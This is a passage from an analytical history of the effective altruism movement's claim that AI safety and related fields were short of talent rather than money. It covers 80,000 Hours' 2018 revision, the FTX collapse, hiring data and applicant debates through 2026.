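For many readers it was nevertheless the more useful description. A mathematics graduate could see that the field lacked a particular sort of researcher rather than general ability, and that becoming one might take many years. The list was less helpful about openings. 80,000 Hours adopted Flynn's name for the missing skill but left his point about institutions' capacity out of its description of AI. The article discussed capacity elsewhere, as something that varied between organisations, so a reader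 who looked only at the part about AI would not have learned how few institutes could employ these researchers.

80,000 Hours was also more direct about the odds in this article. In 2017 Wiblin had recommended applying early for top policy roles and added in brackets that readers should have a back-up plan. The article advised keeping such a plan throughout, because any one attempt would most likely fail: "Probably don't quit your job or bet the farm". It quoted acceptance rates for job applications in general, which gave readers only a rough idea of their chances in AI safety.

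### A route for engineers, and attempts at training

The same month, November 2018, 80,000 Hours published a guide to another route into technical work, machine learning engineering for AI safety, written with Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain. A related podcast episode was titled "PhD or programming? Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer". *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' archive of articles on the subject, also lists a reading syllabus from August 2016, a review of machine learning PhDs from June 2017, and a March 2018 interview with the DeepMind researcher Jan Leike about becoming an alignment researcher.

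Engineers build and run the systems that researchers use in their experiments. A programmer who did not want to spend years on a doctorate could now see a place for their skills. 80,000 Hours was setting a higher bar for the ideal researcher while also drawing attention to engineering for people with a different background. Its 2021 *AI safety researcher career review* also presented engineering as a good alternative for people who did not want to become research scientists.

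Laboratories had started hiring for AI safety before the revision. In the June 2017 interview, Brundage recalled that about three years earlier, some graduate students had been put off AI safety because they doubted there would be any jobs. Since then, universities had begun advertising postdoctoral posts and leading laboratories had begun hiring people to work on safety. The employers that Kaufman listed in January 2019 as having openings for programmers would have needed engineers regardless of what 80,000 Hours called the shortage.

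Other people tried to prepare newcomers. Flynn said in 2017 that several people were considering starting programmes to bring promising recruits into AI strategy. On the technical side, AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and had aspiring researchers work in small teams. RAISE, the education project that Alfrink gave up after its funder withdrew, was building an online course.

A course or camp can raise the number of qualified applicants and give people work to show an employer. This would have helped most where employers had vacancies and could not find suitable people. It would have helped much less at the institutes Flynn described, which lacked clear projects and staff to support new researchers, unless it also produced people who could define projects or run an organisation. The end of RAISE does not show that the field had no use for trainees, since a funder may stop supporting a course that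 finds too few suitable students, teaches what they could learn as well elsewhere, or does not seem good enough.

### How much the revision changed

One way to judge the revision's effect is to check whether earlier texts gave the same advice. Advice that 80,000 Hours or others were already giving in 2015 or 2017 cannot have resulted from an article published in November 2018.

| Advice in late 2018 | Earlier appearance |
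|---|---|
| Keep a back-up plan | December 2015, as fallback jobs in technology; March 2017, for people applying for top policy roles |
| Look beyond the movement's own organisations | March 2017, with lists of government bodies, think tanks and companies |
| Consider technical work without a PhD | December 2015, when 80,000 Hours said some people could skip one |
| Ask which particular ability is scarce | September 2017, in Flynn's post |
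| Expect that institutions cannot use everyone who is able | September 2017, in Flynn's post |
| Treat failure as the most likely result of an application | Not in the 2017 profile, and only hinted at in the interview with Brundage |

By this test, the revision's main contribution was the explicit warning about failure. It also gathered advice that had been scattered across several articles and put it under a title that questioned the phrase "talent gaps". This could have mattered to readers even where the advice was old, because someone who saw "desperate need" in a 2017 title would have had to listen to the interview to learn how few groups were hiring.

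New money explains much of the demand for people. In December 2015, 80,000 Hours had already noted that the shortage of researchers was recent. Spending then tripled by 2017. Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, said in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that its senior staff were spending a lot of their time on the area. The timing supports 80,000 Hours' explanation that new funders had caused the shortage, because the money began to arrive before the appeals of 2017. But more funding would not by itself make the descriptions narrower, since it could just as easily have led employers to create junior posts.

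The descriptions may have narrowed for at least two reasons. 80,000 Hours may have been correcting a misunderstanding, as it said. The field's needs may also have changed, as employers filled the easier jobs and still needed people who could lead research or run an institute. Both were probably happening in 2018, when readers were complaining about the term and good applicants were becoming more common, but the texts from that year do not show how much each contributed.

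The revision is unlikely to have prompted the guide for engineers. The guide appeared in the same month as the article on talent gaps, and 80,000 Hours had presumably been preparing it with Olsson for some time. A simpler explanation is that the laboratories were hiring. The move towards naming specific skills may have made such a guide seem more useful, but both could also have come from the same conversations with employers.

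Finding out whether the revision changed who applied would require comparing applicants' backgrounds before and after November 2018 and asking what advice they had read. The laboratories' hiring would still make the comparison difficult, because a programmer might have applied after reading the new guide or after seeing an advertisement. The applicant who described 20 applications in February 2019 cannot settle the question, because most of those applications were made before the revision could have had much effect.

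In October 2019, 80,000 Hours was still telling readers that people were scarce. Its page *Key ideas* named researchers and operations staff as the shortage in global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most, and added that this field needed money more than AI safety did. A reader choosing a career in AI safety would therefore still have concluded that money was a minor problem there, but would now have known to ask which kinds of people the field needed.

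## How the claim has held up since 2020

In 2018 and 2019, 80,000 Hours had mostly described the shortage by naming the people organisations lacked. By late 2020, Todd was giving equal weight to the organisations' ability to take people on. Over the next two years, the money behind the movement appeared to grow enormously and then fell sharply. That fall greatly weakened the case for saying that people were scarcer than money.

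### Todd's three stages

In November 2020, Arden Koehler, a researcher at the charity 80,000 Hours, interviewed Benjamin Todd for its podcast. In the interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd divided the movement's history into stages by what it lacked most in each.

Around 2012 the movement lacked money. Staff at 80,000 Hours earned about £15,000 a year, so another $100,000 would have paid four of them. After Open Philanthropy and other wealthy donors arrived, the movement lacked people, perhaps just "general junior talented people". Todd thought it had since reached a third stage, in which it lacked specialists and the capacity to find, vet, train and manage newcomers. He suggested that coordination might be the next constraint.

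Todd's second stage affects the dispute over who misread whom. If able beginners were scarce around 2016, readers who took the talent claim as a general appeal were roughly right at first and became wrong as the job market changed. Todd said that a new graduate with no particular training might now find it a little harder to get a job than in 2016. But he was speaking from memory, and one leader in the 2016 survey already preferred experienced generalists to promising young people.

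Todd still thought AI safety was short of researchers. DeepMind, OpenAI and several non-profits had money to hire, and anyone above a certain standard could usually get a job. Koehler asked why they could not spend the money on training people. Todd answered, much as he had in 2015, that the work needed people who cared about making AI safe, and that money did little to produce such people. Fellowships could help, but they took time, so a field that suddenly became rich might be short of researchers for some years.

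Todd took Open Philanthropy's five hires in 2018 as a sign that it still lacked analysts who could start work without much training. But he admitted he did not know its reasons, and thought it might also have been short of managers and trainers.

When Todd mentioned how much of senior managers' time goes into hiring, Koehler pointed out that a shortage of managers is also a shortage of people. Todd had treated it that way himself in 2015. But most people learn to manage by managing, and Koehler partly acknowledged this when she said some of the shortage might just take time to fix. An organisation that needs managers may first have to train junior staff for years, and it needs managers to train them.

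Todd also argued for valuing people over money on grounds that did not depend on the movement's own organisations. He said a motivated person can get paid by a government, university or foundation and work on a neglected problem there. Koehler objected that if such jobs were easy to find, the problem would not be neglected. Todd replied that these were places where nothing would happen unless someone cared about the issue. On his account, the newcomer has to persuade an employer to support the work, which is harder than filling an existing post.

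### The estimate of July 2021

In the interview, Todd guessed that the number of committed people had been growing by about 30% a year and had partly caught up with the money. Eight months later he thought money had pulled ahead again. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he estimated that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruism and that it had about 7,400 active members. He warned that the figures were extremely rough and that the funding total could easily be wrong by $10 billion.

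Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, were expected to give another $16.5 billion. These two sources made up 85% of the total. Most of the FTX money was the estimated value of shares in a private company, and its founders had so far donated only millions of dollars a year.

Todd called the excess of money over ways to use it a "funding overhang". He illustrated it with partly invented numbers, assuming that donors could spend 2% of their capital a year for ever and would employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each:

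annual surplus = 2% × committed funds − 30% × members × $100,000

Todd rounded his 2021 estimates to $50 billion and 7,500 people and got a surplus of $775 million a year. The table uses the unrounded estimates and adds a case without FTX.

| | Committed funds | Members | Funds per member | Annual surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $4.0 million | $125 million |
| July 2021 | $46.1 billion | 7,400 | $6.2 million | $700 million |
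| July 2021 without FTX | $29.6 billion | 7,400 | $4.0 million | $370 million |

Without FTX, the movement had about as much money per member as in 2015. The formula still gives a surplus, as it does whenever funds exceed $1.5 million per member. That threshold would rise to $6 million if donors employed 60% of members at a full cost of $200,000 each. The 2021 surplus would then be only $34 million, and without FTX there would be a shortfall of nearly $300 million. But Todd thought a 2% spending rate might be very cautious, and a higher rate would increase the surplus.

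The formula also leaves out all spending except members' salaries. Donors can buy bed nets or pay academics outside the movement, so Todd limited his claim mainly to work on the long-term future and on the movement itself.

He thought a surplus of this kind made three types of leader especially valuable: researchers who could think of large projects, managers who could run them, and grantmakers who could evaluate them. These correspond to shortages of ideas, management and vetting. Writers on the forum had treated the last two as rival explanations in 2019. He would typically choose an additional well-suited person in such a role over a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million.

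Todd also valued junior and supporting staff at $400,000 to $4 million a year in donations, but he did not expect everyone who wanted these jobs to get one. He had counted about 40 such vacancies in two months on the 80,000 Hours job board, which suggested 240 a year. Perhaps 1,000 early-career members were looking for one, so even if members filled every vacancy, only about a quarter of them could succeed in a given year. He said that mentors were scarce and that the number of these jobs depended on how many leaders were able to create them, even though by his estimate money was more plentiful than ever.

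### The fall in funding and the collapse of FTX

Todd expected the overhang to last for at least five more years. A year later, Todd (2022) wrote in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* that it seemed "to have gone away". He thought the term wrongly suggested that there was a correct amount of money, and preferred to talk about how high the bar for funding was.

Todd measured the funding bar in global health by how much more good a charity did per dollar than cash transfers to poor people. When donors have more money, they fund weaker projects and the bar falls. He estimated the bar at roughly 10 times cash transfers in 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. For work on the long-term future, his guess was 10 units in 2015, 2 in 2021 and 3 in 2022. On that guess, an extra dollar for such work did 50% more good in 2022 than a year earlier, but less than a third as much as in 2015. Money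 was therefore scarcer in 2022 than in 2021, but less scarce than when he first argued that people mattered more.

GiveWell reported a similar reversal in 2022. Previously, it had more money than it could spend on charities that met its standard, but it now expected to find more good opportunities than it could fund. Falling markets had reduced what donors could give, and according to Todd, GiveWell had also found more good opportunities than it expected.

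FTX went bankrupt that November, and in December prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried. In 2021 Todd had warned that the movement's wealth was too concentrated in a few assets and that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, but he had not considered the risk of misconduct.

FTX's collapse eliminated jobs as well as donations. 80,000 Hours had to drop its links to the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation, which it had recommended both as an employer and as a source of grants (*Regarding the collapse of FTX*, 2022). People who had left other jobs to run projects with FTX money needed another funder, even if the movement badly needed their skills.

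How much the loss of FTX funding hurt an organisation depended on what had been limiting its hiring. The invented institute had twelve qualified applicants, enough managers to supervise three recruits and money for five salaries. It could lose the money for two salaries and still hire three people. If it lost the money for three, it could hire only two, and another manager would no longer help. The loss of FTX could therefore turn a shortage of managers into a shortage of money at one organisation and make no difference to hiring at another.

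The collapse of FTX also revived the argument for earning to give. A forum post written afterwards, *EA is constrained by the following formula*, suggested that 80,000 Hours might promote earning to give again, since the move towards direct work had made sense when money was less scarce. Todd had described the success of FTX in 2021 as "arguably a huge vindication of the idea of earning to give", though he thought the extra money made further donors less necessary. 80,000 Hours (2023) later regretted presenting Bankman-Fried as a positive example. If many people earn to give and one becomes a billionaire, most of the money and most of the risk come from that person.

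### Forecasts from 2015

Todd's later estimates make it possible to check most of what he had forecast in 2015.

| Forecast | Outcome | Dependence on particular donors |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants would grow from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Correct: from around $30 million to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017 | Almost entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna |
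| Donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold in a couple of years | Very probably wrong: GiveWell's donors other than Open Philanthropy took four years to double their giving | Bankman-Fried's expected donations would have far exceeded the forecast |
| Money would outgrow people over the next two to five years | Doubtful: Todd thought people might have been catching up from 2017 to 2019, and money moved clearly ahead only in 2021 | About $31 billion of roughly $36 billion in growth came from Good Ventures and FTX |
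| Direct work would not grow tenfold within a few years | Correct: some of the central organisations had roughly doubled their staff by 2021 | Much less |

The forecast about direct work depended least on a donor's fortune. Todd based it on the time it takes to train and trust people, and the charities' slow growth is consistent with that. But they may also have chosen to grow slowly for other reasons, such as uncertainty about their plans.

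Todd calculated in 2015 that Open Philanthropy would need to give away well over $400 million a year, but in 2021 its three-year average was still about $240 million. It had kept its giving steady for several years to evaluate its progress and build up its staff, so a lack of staff could slow down spending as well as hiring.

In 2015 Todd had also argued that donors can fill a funding gap quickly, while a trusted team takes years to assemble. FTX's collapse in 2022 showed that money can disappear just as quickly. Someone who had spent six years preparing for direct work because of his forecast would have started looking for a job in 2021, when there was a very large surplus of funds, or a year or two later, when the FTX money was gone.

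### The Centre for Effective Altruism's hiring figures

In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism released figures on its recruitment between January 2021 and April 2022. It was growing rapidly then, and nearly doubled its staff in 2021. The figures cover 12 of the 34 roles in its records. The Centre ran full searches for seven of them, including events generalist, executive assistant and product manager. For the other five, it invited people to express interest but was not actively trying to fill the roles.

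On average, about 54 people applied for each role. The full searches produced seven hires, and the open invitations produced none. The Centre first reported that it had hired 2.4% of applicants in the full searches, but this figure left out a search that ended without a hire. A commenter divided the seven hires by all the applications and got 1.85%, which the Centre agreed was more useful. The difference between the percentages implies that roughly 85 people applied for the job left out of the first figure, well above the average.

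Of the 52 people who applied to the Centre to be a product manager, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had an interview with the people operations team and two did a work trial. The Centre hired one. Technology companies that used the recruiting platform Ashby made offers to about one in twelve applicants for similar posts and hired about 4%, because half of the people turned the offers down. The commenter therefore considered the Centre much more selective, since it had made only one offer among 52 applicants.

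A member of the Centre's staff replied that acceptance rates depend heavily on advertising. The Centre had advertised a later search for a product manager on job boards outside the movement and received 113 applications, compared with 52 in the earlier search, although its hiring standard had not really changed. If each search produced one hire, the larger pool alone would cut the acceptance rate by more than half. None of the finalists in the earlier search had held the title of product manager, which suggests that experienced candidates were scarce even among 52 applicants.

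The Centre's experience also shows that an organisation can reject most applicants and still absorb new staff quickly. With enough money, the Centre grew far faster than the 25% a year in the earlier example of an organisation with 20 staff, even though it rejected about 98% of applicants in these searches.

Applying took less time than people might have expected from the case of the applicant rejected in 2019. The Centre estimated that applicants who passed the initial screen for a full search spent an average of 1.9 hours on later stages, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.6 hours. The estimate excludes the initial form, and people who reached a work trial spent much longer.

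The Centre had an interest in not discouraging people. Its summary originally described the chance of getting an offer as similar to the industry average, but a staff member removed that sentence after the commenter called it extremely misleading.

### What leaders wanted in 2024

In 2024, Rethink Priorities worked with the Centre and 80,000 Hours to survey 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders from organisations that build and support the movement. Respondents had 30 minutes, and some found the questions too difficult. The organisers had chosen attendees partly for their knowledge of branding and funding, so the group did not represent the movement's employers as a whole. A shorter survey of other organisations received only seven replies.

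Respondents rated how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 out of 7, and philosophical training came last with 3.0. Management, government and policy expertise, and media experience also scored highly. Leaders had asked for managers and policy experts since 2017, so these needs had persisted through several changes in funding.

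The survey also improved on the 2017 and 2018 dollar questions, which had asked about losing an existing employee for three years. Respondents now imagined a typical hiring search and said how much money would make up for taking their second choice instead of their first, and how much for leaving the post empty.

| Average value | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
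| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Someone with the potential of a typical hire joining the movement | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The first row comes closest to what an applicant adds by applying, if the second choice would otherwise get the job. The junior figure is about a twelfth of the average that leaders gave for a recent junior hire in 2018, when the question did not account for the possibility of replacing that person.

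These averages imply that the best applicant was worth about one and a half times the second best. Greg had mentioned ratios of 1.3 and three in the October 2018 discussion, without any data, and these answers are much nearer 1.3. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring. An organisation could therefore have a capable runner-up and still sensibly leave a second post unfilled.

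Employers may also overestimate how well they can distinguish between their top two candidates. In a later discussion of the survey, a commenter named Jason compared hiring with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The SAT has far more scored items than most job applications, but it still cannot reliably identify the best student in a large group of good ones. If an employer repeated a search five times and chose three or four different people, the difference between the first and second choice would be smaller than it appeared.

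Extra money had also become useful again. According to leaders, the median organisation could take a one-year grant of $5 million before further spending became less than half as cost-effective as its spending at the time. The total was $86.25 million, apparently for 11 organisations. They could therefore have used much more money, though they might have spent a lot of it on events, advertising or grants rather than on staff.

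Respondents had reasons to give high answers, since they led organisations that seek donations and many of them worked on attracting people to the movement. Rethink Priorities noted that their answers would seem to justify spending $2 million a year on a project that brought in one typical junior employee annually. But the question assumed that the newcomer would achieve as much as someone an organisation had chosen to hire. A project that attracts a capable person who never finds suitable work may achieve much less.

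### Renewed complaints from applicants

The 2019 dispute returned in similar terms. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) reported applying for about 25 jobs since January. Each had attracted hundreds of applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200. Ball argued that organisations should recruit from directories and professional networks before running long public searches, and that urging people to consider a career in the movement could damage its reputation if there were too few jobs.

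A commenter with hiring experience estimated that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy had no chance, because many people fill in forms automatically. Bella, who worked at 80,000 Hours, said her five hiring rounds there had drawn 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107 applicants. She pointed out that the charity's job board listed 715 vacancies, far more than the movement's best-known organisations could offer. She did not know how many people had applied for them.

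Some of the best evidence of continuing shortages came from animal advocacy. A commenter named Lauren, apparently from the recruitment charity Animal Advocacy Careers, had data on 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024. Employers readvertised 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. These figures record what employers did, so they are more informative than asking employers whether they feel short of talent. But the definition of high-impact jobs included those that needed scarce skills, so some of the difference was to be expected. Employers also didn't need to readvertise most of the high-impact jobs.

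In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (13 February 2026), Nick asked why top candidates still struggled to get jobs. He thought well-funded organisations facing urgent problems should create more jobs if hundreds of excellent people were applying. If most readers could help only by donating or volunteering, he wanted career advisers to say so plainly.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied the same day. He wrote that many applicants had excellent credentials but lacked the particular skills or knowledge of effective altruism or AI safety that a job required. He added that needing more people to work on a problem "doesn't necessarily mean that orgs have the management capacity to absorb more people", and recommended looking outside the movement's own organisations. In Ball's thread, he had said that the problems could be short of talent even if the movement was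 not.

Nick answered that employers with 300 good applicants naturally choose whoever needs the least supervision. In his view, this showed they had plenty of candidates. He wrote that during the Covid pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed staff hired quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. He asked why, if managers were the limit, funders did not put more money into middle managers and training.

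One participant, who had worked at two of the movement's organisations, thought experienced managers were scarce and warned that a charity that hires too fast can spend more without doing more good. Another, discussing Google's hiring, pointed out that a company with nearly 50,000 staff can take more risk on each recruit than a small charity can. But a third, who had spoken to many mid-career people, said that organisations often preferred candidates with a couple of years in the movement to those with more management experience from elsewhere. If so, employers were worsening their own shortage of managers, and more money for training would only partly help.

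Everyone in this exchange had some stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours exists to persuade people to work on these problems, and Nick was writing from the applicants' side. Barnes nevertheless conceded the point that mattered most to applicants, that organisations might have no room for them. A critic compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers, leaving the others with a wasted journey even if the advertisement was true.

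AI safety came up repeatedly, but mostly without figures. One commenter thought there were not enough jobs for half of the good people who wanted to work on AI. Todd had said in 2020 that anyone above a certain standard could usually find a job in technical safety research. Both could be right if many good candidates fall below that standard or want other kinds of work.

Mentored research programmes such as MATS and courses such as BlueDot's are meant to help people reach it. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that these programmes should already be supplying many useful recruits, so a lack of training could not be the main problem. The manager who had complained about poor training replied that she did not know the AI side well, but believed that only exceptionally skilled people got into such programmes. Neither gave figures for how many graduates found research jobs, which would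 help to show whether the field was shorter of mentors or of employers with room for the graduates.
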